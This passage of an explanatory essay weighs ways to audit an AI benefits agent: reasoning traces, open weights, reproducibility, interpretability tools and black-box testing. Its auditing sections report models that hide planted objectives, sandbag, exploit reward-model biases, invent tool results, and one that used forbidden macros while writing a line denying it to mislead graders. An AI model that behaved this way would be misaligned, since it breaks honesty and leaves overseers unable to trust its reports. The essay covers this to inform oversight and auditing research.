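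*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) reports a study in which 50 people looked for errors that the researchers had inserted into GPT-5's reasoning. With plain step-by-step reasoning, participants found the faulty step 95.5% of the time and raised false alarms on 7.7% of sound examples. With the most popular format, which set out a plan and then carried it out, they found the faulty step 57.1% of the time and raised false alarms on 19.2% of sound examples, so a tidier layout that readers like can still make reasoning harder to check.

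The reasoning in that study averaged about four steps, and every final answer was correct. Real traces can run to tens of thousands of tokens. People interviewed for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) found long traces repetitive and overwhelming, and lost track of the reasoning when the model went back to correct itself. Highlighting key passages may not solve this. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) cites evidence that highlighting helps people recognise right answers but can also make wrong ones more persuasive.

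The most worrying result for an audit rule is that readers often miss omissions. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people one AI judgement about a moral situation, with the reasoning behind it, and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. When the researchers had inserted a contradiction, 69% of readers reported an error, and when they had inserted an invented detail, 66.3% did. When they had removed an important step, only 39.4% reported an error, compared with 15.5% when nothing was wrong. Omissions were also the most common flaw in the reasoning that models produced unprompted by the researchers. The hint experiments and the thyroid experiment both found traces that left out something important.

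Confident wording made readers less likely to report an error. People who agreed with the verdict also trusted the system more and found fewer faults in its reasoning. If that holds for benefit claims, a caseworker who already agrees with the refusal is a poor choice to audit the agent's reasoning trace.

### What the claimant's trace could show

If the city in the invented example had the raw trace, a reviewer could see reasoning that the log can't show. The model's reasoning identified the conflict between the two income figures. It then raised the option of passing the file to a caseworker, but apparently dropped it because the framework's instructions were to record a decision. It then fell back on "refuse when in doubt". This wouldn't prove that any one line caused the refusal, but the reviewer would know to check the date of the £2,050 and which instructions to test first.

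Traces could also help with the model update, if the city had kept some from before the update. If the old version's traces regularly mention sending doubtful claims to a caseworker and the new version's never do, the city has good reason to run the same claims through both versions.

The trace would help least in showing whether her address affected the decision. If the model wrote that her street had a lot of fraud, the city would have a serious problem and an obvious place to start investigating, but the city would learn very little if the trace didn't mention her street. The model hardly needs written reasoning to compare two income figures with a limit, so the address could tilt the decision, as the patient's sex did in the thyroid cases, and the trace would still look complete. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes scoring traces on legibility,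 or whether people can follow them, and coverage, or whether they contain the reasoning needed to reach the answer. "Income above the limit, therefore refuse" would score well on both even if her street had influenced the decision. To find out whether it had, someone would have to examine the model's internal activity or rerun the claim with a different address.

If the model came from OpenAI, the city would have a summary instead of the raw trace, and only if the integrator had switched summaries on before her claim arrived. It might also have an encrypted block that only OpenAI can read.

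## Fourth view: the model's weights must be open

Supporters of the fourth view want open weights because whoever holds the weights can investigate a decision without the provider's cooperation. If the integrator had built the benefit agent on an open-weight model, the city, or a firm it hired, could download the weights and run the model on its own machines, and nobody would need OpenAI to decrypt the agent's reasoning.

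Downloaded weights don't change by themselves, so the city would know which version handled each claim, and no provider could update the agent overnight. The claimant's payslips could stay on the city's servers. No provider could insert a hidden message ahead of the system prompt, and the city could keep the raw reasoning trace. If the claimant appealed two years later, the city could run her claim through the same model, even if the developer had stopped offering it. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) notes that a downloaded model stays usable even if its developer changes the terms for newer versions.

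Outsiders can also study the model without asking permission. Young's hint tests and the thyroid experiment by Bürger and colleagues both relied on open-weight models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter signed by many companies, argues that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect".

### Grades of openness

At the closed end of the scale, customers can only send a model inputs over the internet and get outputs back, and the provider keeps everything else. With open weights, they can download the model itself. A fully open model also comes with its training data and code. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives GPT-NeoX, from the research group EleutherAI, as an example of a fully open model. It rates BLOOM one grade less open because its licence restricts how people may use it.

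GSA's final clause defines three kinds of openness, according to the summary in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the usual definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024.

| Term | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Fully open model (GSA) | Anyone can inspect the architecture, weights, code and datasets, including those for training and testing |
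| Open-weight model (GSA) | The weights are public, but the matching training code and data are not |
| Open-LLM component (GSA) | Free, open-source software that anyone may use, study, modify and pass on |
| Open-source AI (Open Source Initiative) | Weights, code and "sufficiently detailed information" about the training data, with freedom to use, study, modify and share the system |

*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) points out that the Initiative doesn't require the training data itself. A developer that published its code and a careful description of its data could therefore meet the Initiative's definition but not GSA's definition of "fully open". The reverse also seems possible. GSA asks that people be able to inspect everything, so a model whose licence forbade commercial use might be fully open under GSA's definition but would not be open source under the Initiative's.

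According to Will, a federal prime contractor need not pass the clause's foreign-control requirements down to fully open models or open-source components, but this exception doesn't cover open-weight models. If an agent combined an open-source framework with an open-weight model, the exception would cover only the framework.

### Questions that need the training data

Suppose the city reran the claim many times and found that the model refused people from the claimant's street more often than people from elsewhere. The city could establish this with the weights alone, but it couldn't tell from them what in the training had caused the pattern. The cause might be news stories about benefit fraud, old tribunal records, or later training that rewarded caution. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) describes open weights as "only the finished artifact" and argues that outsiders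 can't fully understand the reasons for a model's behaviour without its training data and post-training methods.

The training data would also help the city judge its own tests. If the model got excellent results on published tribunal cases, the city could check whether it had been trained on those cases and their outcomes.

Still, having the data wouldn't settle the matter quickly. To prove that particular documents caused the behavior, someone might have to train the model again without them, which would cost more than any city would pay. The developer needs to know the origin to repair the model, but for her appeal the claimant only has to show that her address changed the result.

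### Why the weights don't explain a refusal

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies Amazon Ergo as the leading American open-weight model. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights. Reading them at one per second would take roughly 35,000 years and would not reveal a rule. Ordinary software might contain a line that refuses claims from a certain postcode, and a programmer could find it by searching. A language model has no such line, because whatever it learned about the postcode is spread across a great many weights, each of which also contributes to unrelated outputs.

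The weights are also the same for every claim. If the agent approved a neighbour's claim that morning, it used the same weights, so the difference between the two decisions must come from the inputs or from chance. The prompt, the framework's instructions and the tool results aren't in the weights, so the city would still need the action log.

### The same input can produce different outputs

Even with the weights and the exact input, a rerun may not reproduce the refusal. The most familiar reason is that the software usually samples, meaning it picks each token at random according to the probabilities the model assigns. The operator can turn this off by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the software always take the most probable token.

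Outputs can vary even then, because computers round numbers as they add them, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives this example:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is too small to change the huge number it is added to. A model does an enormous number of additions for every token, so small differences like this arise constantly.

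Thinking Machines Lab attributes the change in order between runs to batching. A server handles several users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects how the software divides up its sums. The answer to a benefit claim can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server at the time. The lab rejects the common explanation, which is that the parts of a graphics processor (GPU) work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order. It shows that one GPU can multiply the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times and get identical results.

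Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show how tiny differences grow. In one of their examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the model wrote a different word and everything after it followed from different text. They ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of one reasoning model on a maths contest had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the combinations. With 32-bit arithmetic it had none. (The contest has only 30 problems, so each is worth over three points. On a larger set of maths problems, the same model's figure was about one point.)

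Engineers can remove most of this variation, but this makes the model run more slowly. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that SGLang, a free program for running models, adopted this method, with an average slowdown of 34%. SGLang also lets the user fix a "seed" for each request, which makes even random sampling repeatable. LMSYS recommends this deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

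*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) later tested the repeatable modes of SGLang and a similar program, vLLM, by comparing the scores that a model computes for every possible next token. On one small model, three of the four configurations matched every time, but on another, all four produced mismatches in every category of test. A mismatch often won't change the chosen word, but a buyer shouldn't assume that a setting labelled "deterministic" makes every model repeatable. Qin and colleagues also built a system that matched in all 5,488 of their comparisons across seven models, and mathematical proofs cover much of its design.

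A city that wanted exact reruns would have to preserve more than the weights. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) finds that the number format can change the output, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) finds that GPU models, driver versions and library updates can too. The city would also have to use the repeatable mode from the start. If the agent decided the claim in the ordinary mode, reruns in the repeatable mode will match each other but may not match the original decision.

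Few operators are likely to accept that for live traffic. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which a single request for a repeatable answer cut the throughput of the whole batch by 56%. A less demanding approach is to run the disputed claim a few hundred times and count the refusals. If the model refuses in 98% of runs, recreating the original word for word hardly matters. If it refuses in 55%, the claimant learns that her case was close to a coin toss, which one exact replay would not have shown.

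### How far open models trail

Requiring open weights means giving up the most capable models. On 3 December 2026, Raschka compared models on an index meant to track progress over several years. Claude Fable 5.2, a closed model from Anthropic, led with 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon Ergo scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the true lag could be longer.

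The gap also depends on the date and the measure. When Moonshot launched Kimi in October, before releasing its weights, the model scored 55 on a different index. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58. By early December, Kimi trailed the top closed models by 11 or 12 points on that index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) caution in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against measuring models from different periods with one set of benchmarks, since each benchmark reflects what mattered when it was designed.

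A lag of three to six months probably matters little for comparing two income figures with a limit. The hardware may be a bigger obstacle. At 16 bits per weight, Ergo would need about 2.2 terabytes of memory, far more than any single GPU has. A city that couldn't afford the machines might use a smaller model or rent space from a hosting company. If it rented, its control over versions and privacy would depend on another contract.

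### The House chairmen's report

The best open-weight models are Chinese, which makes this view politically awkward in the United States. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a report on American companies' use of these models. It compares them to Huawei's network equipment, which spread because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment.

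The chairmen warn that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect, and that anyone can strip the safeguards from one powerful model for a few thousand dollars. Citing federal investigations, they also accuse major Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to copy the capabilities of American models. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, counts 12 recommendations, including a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

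The first warning is a serious objection to treating open weights as transparency, because the city could have all of a model's weights and still not know that the developer had trained it to behave badly only in rare circumstances.

The companies' evidence to the investigators was less alarming. According to IANS, Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and the committees accept that this substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. DoorDash estimated that replacing one embedded model would take six months, but said it could switch models almost immediately for most of its other uses. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer.

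The July letter contains the fullest defence of open models, although it came out four months before the report and so doesn't respond to it. More than 230 companies signed the letter, including DoorDash (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The signatories argue that open models let customers avoid dependence on one provider and let many teams find and fix weaknesses. Many of them sell chips, hosting or software that open models need, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome. But they also concede that modified versions are hard to trace once a developer releases a model's weights.

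In one of the report's own cases, Anysphere built Composer 2, the flagship model of its Cursor coding product, on a base model from Moonshot. The public found out only after an independent developer identified the base model. Cursor's customers didn't know they were using it, even though anyone could download it. The chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models behind a product and where they came from. A city buying a benefits agent would need such a list before open weights could help it.

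### What the city could test

Open weights would not help with the refusal in the example, because a closed model produced it. If the city had chosen an open-weight model and kept the full input, it could rerun the claim with one thing changed at a time. It could delete "refuse when in doubt", replace the £2,050 with £1,750, or give the claimant an address across town. It would need to run each version enough times to tell a real difference from chance. It could also test the model update by running the same claim on the old and new weights, if it had kept both.

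An integrator could also try most of these changes on a closed model while the provider still offered the same version. But it would have to trust that the provider's hidden message and server settings had stayed the same, whereas the city could check both if it had its own copy.

None of these reruns would show whether the £2,050 was out of date. If changing the address turned refusals into awards, the city would know that the address affected the decision, but not what the model had inferred from it.

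## Fifth view: the model's internal computation must be explained

Rerunning the agent with a different address could show that the address changed the result. On the fifth view, though, the agent remains a black box until someone can explain how the model's internal computation led it to refuse the claim.

The case for this view is strongest where other evidence can't show what influenced a decision. A reasoning trace can leave out an influence, as it did in the thyroid experiment, and reruns reveal one only in the claims that somebody thinks to rerun. If engineers understood how the model's computation produces a decision, they could predict how it would handle untested claims, and might fix a fault before it affected anyone.

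### Rudin's argument for readable models

Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that firms making high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read directly, instead of trying to explain models they can't. Researchers usually used "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the imitation matched the original everywhere, nobody would need the original. So it must differ from the original somewhere, and the people relying on it don't know where.

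An imitation can also give the right output for the wrong reasons. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores from COMPAS, the secret tool that American courts consult, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

Her alternative is a model that the CORELS program learned from data in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. Its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 facts about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of those facts, about 73% of people will have at least one error in their file (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

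Rudin argues that, contrary to a common assumption, a readable model need not be less accurate, at least where the data are meaningful facts in a table. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Readable results helped the team find mistakes in the data, and correcting those improved the predictions significantly.

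She suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs as well. A weaker rule would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate readable models are at the same task.

### What her rule would do to an agent

A flat ban on models that nobody can read would exclude every agent built on today's language models, including those with open weights. Rudin's rule is narrower, because it applies only where a readable model does equally well. The benefit decision depended only on whether an income was above £1,900. One line of ordinary code can check that as accurately as any language model, so under Rudin's rule the city would have to stop using the model for that decision.

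It could still use the model to read the documents, since no short list of rules can cover every payslip layout or a letter from a former employer. The model would pass an income figure to the code, and a caseworker could check it against the payslip. The claimant's address would then have almost no way to affect the result.

That is a good outcome for Rudin, and many agents probably use a language model for decisions like this one that don't need it. Her rule is less useful when the judgement depends on language, such as whether a claimant had a good reason for reporting a change late. Her evidence comes mostly from predictions based on tables of facts, and she accepts that applying the rule too broadly could discourage companies from useful work.

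### Language models built to be readable

A language model could satisfy Rudin if people could understand the model's own computation. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes an attempt to make this possible by training models with most of their weights forced to zero, so each part connects to only a few others. The researchers then removed everything a model didn't need for one simple task, and called what remained a circuit. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predicted text about equally well. When the researchers instead removed only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed, which is good evidence that they had found the part of the model that does the task.

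*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes down to single weights. It reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models have an explanation of their own, which is not true of dense models. (The zeros need no explanation.)

These research models are far from capable of running the benefit agent. The 2026 paper describes them as having "some language modeling capability", and Pythia-70m, the dense model it uses for comparison, has about 70 million weights, while Amazon Ergo has 1.1 trillion. The 16-fold figure compares models of similar skill, so it leaves out whatever resources are needed to bring a sparse model up to that level.

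Researchers can also train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two, and study the sparse model to learn about the dense one. But Rudin's objection to imitations applies here too, because the sparse model may not work the same way as the dense one.

### Finding features

Most interpretability research, which explains a model's outputs by its internal computation, therefore deals with ordinary models after training. As a model reads the benefit claim, it computes activations for each token, a long list of numbers at every layer. A single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept across many of them. Researchers look instead for features, which are patterns of activation that each correspond to one concept. A common tool for finding them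 is the sparse autoencoder:

1. Run the model on a great deal of text and record its activations.
2. Train a second network to rebuild each set of activations by combining a few patterns from a large dictionary, which it learns during training.
3. Collect the passages in which each pattern is most active, and have a person or another model name what they share.

The training in step 2 minimises this sum:

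error in the rebuilt activations + penalty for using many patterns at once

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, Anthropic's researchers found a feature that was active on text about law and government in Texas.

The features' names are the least secure part. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that training doesn't supply them, and that a name that fits one body of text may not fit another. A feature labelled "high-crime area" might respond to any inner-city street. The claim form contains the address, so features connected with the area would probably be active whether or not they affected the refusal.

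### Tracing features to an output

Circuit tracing, which Anthropic published in March 2025, tries to show which features do have an effect. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out the method. They train a replacement model in which features do the work of the original's neurons. For one particular prompt, they add correction terms so that the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original. They then calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one:

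contribution of A to B = activity of A × strength of the connection from A to B

The result is an attribution graph, which runs from the words of the prompt to the next token. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so software removes the minor ones. This typically leaves about a tenth of the features and other nodes, and reduces the behaviour the graph explains by about a fifth.

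*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". A more direct route also ran from Dallas to Austin. The model therefore seems to have both worked out the answer in two steps and used a shortcut.

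The researchers got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Even in those cases, they think they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. A trained person could often identify the main mechanism in ten minutes and the overall picture within one or two hours, though checking could take longer.

Rudin's objection applies here too, since the graph describes a replacement model that may not work like the original. Without the correction terms, the best replacement for a small test model predicted the same next token as that model on only half the test prompts. Adding the correction terms makes the outputs match, but nobody can interpret those terms.

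The original method also didn't explain why attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a language model draws on, selected particular tokens. In the benefit case, the method might have shown that the £2,050 contributed to the refusal, but not why the model used that figure instead of the payslips. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added attention to the graphs.

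Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free version of the tools for popular open-weight models. A city with its own copy of such a model could try the tools on a disputed claim.

### Altering a feature to test the explanation

An attribution graph is a hypothesis, and researchers test it by changing features inside the original model. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they instead suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model identifies the state before naming its capital.

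A less clear-cut case involved a model that researchers had trained to cater to known biases in the systems that score AI answers, including a bias towards chocolate in recipes. Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". In the graph, the features for those biases contributed only weakly to that answer, and other routes contributed more. Yet when the researchers suppressed the bias features, the answer changed to "vegetables". An address could likewise contribute little on the graph and still change the decision on a borderline claim.

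Some of these tests are weaker than they look because, for certain features, the way the researchers make the change guarantees the effect the graph predicts. The researchers therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's final output.

### Describing activations in words

Few people can read an attribution graph, and newer tools are meant to describe activations in English. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. The training used questions with known answers, such as whether a film review was positive. They tested the oracles on models trained to hint at a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. The margin was smaller on a test with hidden instructions, where the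 oracle scored 59% against 52%. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies faults in the standard training recipe, including in one of its main datasets, and proposes fixes.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the need for known answers. One model writes a description of an activation, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both for a close match, so the description has to carry real information. They score it as:

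variation explained = 1 − (rebuilding error ÷ natural variation in the activations)

A perfect score is 1, and their tools reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

One of their examples resembles the benefit claim. Claude Opus 4.6 had to do a sum with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The right answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own figure. An attribution graph supported this, since the model's attention to its earlier answer was stronger than its attention to the tool's result. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the point where the model gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the mismatch and had not planned to deceive. This is close to what the claimant would want, an account of which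 of two conflicting figures a model used. (In her case, of course, the model chose the wrong one.)

The descriptions also contain many false statements. Given a passage about Korean history, the tool might name a source that the passage never mentions. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur over several tokens are more often true, so the researchers read the descriptions for repeated themes. When they edited a description of a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" and fed the change back into the model, the rhyme changed only about half the time. A city could use such a description as a lead, but it shouldn't quote one in a letter to a claimant.

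### Would a different address have changed the result?

The claimant's question is about what the model would have done otherwise, and the description tools have done poorly on it.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave a small open-weight model 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marked the right answer in the first 30 and a wrong answer in the last. When the model got the last question wrong, they asked it again without the square to find out whether the square had caused the mistake. Another model then tried to judge the same thing from a description of the first model's activations at the square.

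Scores rose early in the tool's training and then levelled off. Redesigning the tool raised its scores on most of the researchers' other tests but not on this one. The researchers suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done with a different input.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested three activation-based tools on more natural behaviour. The task was to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change what the model did. None of the tools improved on predictions made from the transcript alone, even after Claude Fable 5 optimised the use of each one overnight. The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour. But in cases where the edit changed the behaviour, they explicitly said that the detail caused the behaviour only 0.6% of the time.

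This is currently the most serious evidence against the fifth view, because it concerns what a rule would require. It is stronger evidence against reading activations than against altering them. Swapping Texas for California did establish a cause, but only after someone had found the right features.

### What access buys an auditor

The same tools may be better at finding out whether a model has a hidden tendency in the first place. In a 2025 auditing game, four teams of people searched a model for an objective its makers had planted, which was to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored. Three teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that AI agents that later investigated the same model were better at finding the root cause when they had activation descriptions. But in another game, auditors couldn't reliably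 tell which models were hiding their abilities, even with access to activations (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*).

Human teams are expensive, and nobody can play the same game twice, so AuditBench uses an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, to examine 56 models. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and has been trained not to disclose it. The investigator can always chat with the model, and in most set-ups it also has one extra tool. It then makes ten guesses about the behaviour, and a run succeeds if any guess is right.

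| Extra tool | Looks inside the model? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from an automated testing program | No | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | Yes | 22.3% |
| A helper model writes varied prompts and the openings of the replies | No | 51.6% |
| A helper model gets the target to write the user's messages | No | 53.2% |
| A helper model gets the target to continue plain text | No | 58.0% |

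The best tools didn't examine the model's internals. Most of their advantage came on models that had learned their behaviour from training documents that described it. On the hardest group of models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Tools that examined internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, but lowered it slightly on models trained more strongly not to confess.

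Tools that examine a model's internals made a big difference in some cases. One group of models had a planted bias against AI regulation, and the investigator found it in only one of 16 runs by chatting with them. That rose to eight runs with sparse autoencoders and 14 with activation oracles, but it was 15 with two tools that didn't examine the models' internals.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the investigator often had the right clue but didn't use it. One model cheated on programming tasks by hardcoding the answers to tests. The autoencoder turned up features about the format of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. A more capable investigator might do better, and the researchers expect the gap to narrow. Each model was also deliberately trained to have one narrow behaviour, which may make it easier to audit than a model whose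 faults arose by accident.

Auditors do better when a model isn't hiding anything. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic openly and did not flag two harmless ones.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, make the general case for giving auditors more than the ability to send queries. They distinguish these main kinds of access:

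| Access | What the auditor gets | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Test questions, and a search for prompts that cause failures |
| Grey-box | Some internal data, such as the probability of each token | More efficient searches for failures |
| White-box | Weights, activations, and the ability to train the model further | Stronger attacks, interpretability, and a search for dormant abilities |
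| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents and internal test results | Tracing a fault to a decision the developer made |

Proponents of this view argue that queries can prove a fault exists, but no finite number of them can prove that it doesn't. Suppose an auditor worries that a model flatters users according to their politics. She could collect many answers that show no such bias. But if she examined the model's activations, she might find that nothing in them distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones, which would be stronger evidence that the bias is absent. This method works less well for an address that the model reads on a form, because the activations will almost certainly contain some trace of it.

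Developers worry that auditors might leak the weights. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could run their tests through a restricted interface without copying anything, or work on the developer's premises, as nuclear inspectors do.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include at least query access, because queries work on any model, carry fewer risks than deeper access, and show how the system would behave in use.

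AuditBench seems to favour the query side, but it tested only part of what Casper and colleagues want. It compared interpretability tools without giving the investigator the developer's training data or records, which can be decisive. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered some English prompts in Russian, activation descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a Russian speaker despite the English prompts. The researchers then searched the training data and found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the answers.

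### From one token to a run of hundreds of steps

An attribution graph explains the choice of one token. If an agent makes 200 model calls in a run and writes 300 tokens in each, explaining all 60,000 tokens at an hour per graph would take one person about 30 years of full-time work.

An auditor would pick out the few tokens that mattered, but even those would be hard to explain. If ten tokens were decisive and the method had an independent one-in-four chance of working on each, the chance of explaining all ten would be about one in a million. The successes would probably cluster, so the real odds should be better. The graphs also grow with the length of the input, and an agent's input gets longer with every step.

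Choosing the right token to explain is also a problem. In the benefit case, the obvious choice is "refuse" in the final tool call, but if the model had already written "So refuse" in its reasoning, the graph might lead mostly back to those words. The auditor would then need another graph for those words, and perhaps several more for the sentences before them.

The 2026 work on agents mostly explains single moments in a run. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a task in which Claude Mythos Preview was not allowed to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its script declaring that it hadn't. The activation descriptions described that line as a way to mislead whoever graded the work, which the model's visible output didn't mention. Bazzani and Mossing gave a small model clerical jobs it couldn't complete because a tool was broken. When the model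 invented a result without admitting it, they checked the activation descriptions for signs that it was representing the result as false, and sometimes found phrases such as "mock license records".

Describing every token of a long run is impractical, so the researchers also tried averaging the activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. Averaging made invented results easier to detect, as long as the stretch was no longer than the invention, because signs of the invention were present throughout. It made secret words harder to detect, because they showed up mainly at one point. An auditor who didn't know how the address had affected the model wouldn't know which length to choose. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes early work on sparse autoencoders that average over a whole conversation turn. Its researchers compare this work to preliminary results shared at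 a lab meeting.

### What success would look like

A fair test of the fifth view would use agents in which researchers had planted known influences, such as a bias against certain streets. One group of auditors would get the logs and reasoning traces of long runs, and another would get the same material plus the interpretability tools. Both groups would predict, for each refusal, whether a different address would have changed it, and researchers would check the predictions by rerunning the agents with different addresses. If the group with the tools did clearly better on models as large as those that firms deploy, and did not blame the address where it made no difference, a regulator would have good reason to require the tools.

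The tools would also have to be reliable enough that finding no problem is good evidence that a model is safe. Lindsey and colleagues caution that finding no problem with their 2025 methods would be only modest evidence of safety, because the methods would have a significant chance of missing one.

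## Sixth view: test the agent and hold someone answerable, without explaining its workings

The sixth view is that a city can use a black-box agent if it measures how often the whole agent decides claims correctly, limits what the agent can do, gives caseworkers the power to reverse its decisions, and compensates people for wrong ones. The city then doesn't have to wait for tools that reliably explain the agent's workings, which might be a long way off.

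### Medicines, judges and machines

Medicine is the usual precedent. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. They relied on results in patients. Relying on explanations has sometimes done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a plausible theory that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, and only clinical trials showed that the theory was false.

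By the same reasoning, a hospital should choose the more accurate diagnostic program even if nobody can read it, because patients will suffer if the readable one misses their illness. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, note that some writers call the preference for readable systems a "lethal prejudice". They reply that a preference for accurate black boxes may be one too, because patients benefit only if doctors interpret the output properly. (Rudin would deny that the hospital usually has to choose.)

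Good results can also mislead if the test measures the wrong thing. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network for predicting deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The prediction was correct, because hospitals sent those patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the network to decide who could do without intensive care would have put patients with asthma in danger. Proponents of testing can fairly say that the hospital should test the decision it intends to make. Caruana's group preferred a less accurate model that let them see and correct the weight it gave to asthma.

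Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that people are black boxes too. A loan officer may favour a well-groomed applicant without realising it. A judge may decide what outcome is fair and then look for a precedent, and appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible. People accept such decisions if the stated reasons are good enough. The paper therefore argues that demanding an account of a machine's inner workings holds it to a standard that no human meets.

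Zerilli and colleagues favour a right to the kind of explanation that people give. They think the standard should depend on the stakes, whether a person or a machine decides. Parole decisions would need regular independent monitoring as well as certification, while certification might be enough for a system that recommends films. One might object that an agent decides every claim in a city, while a prejudiced caseworker decides only some. Zerilli and colleagues would answer that greater reach raises the stakes, and that a person with the same reach should face the same standard.

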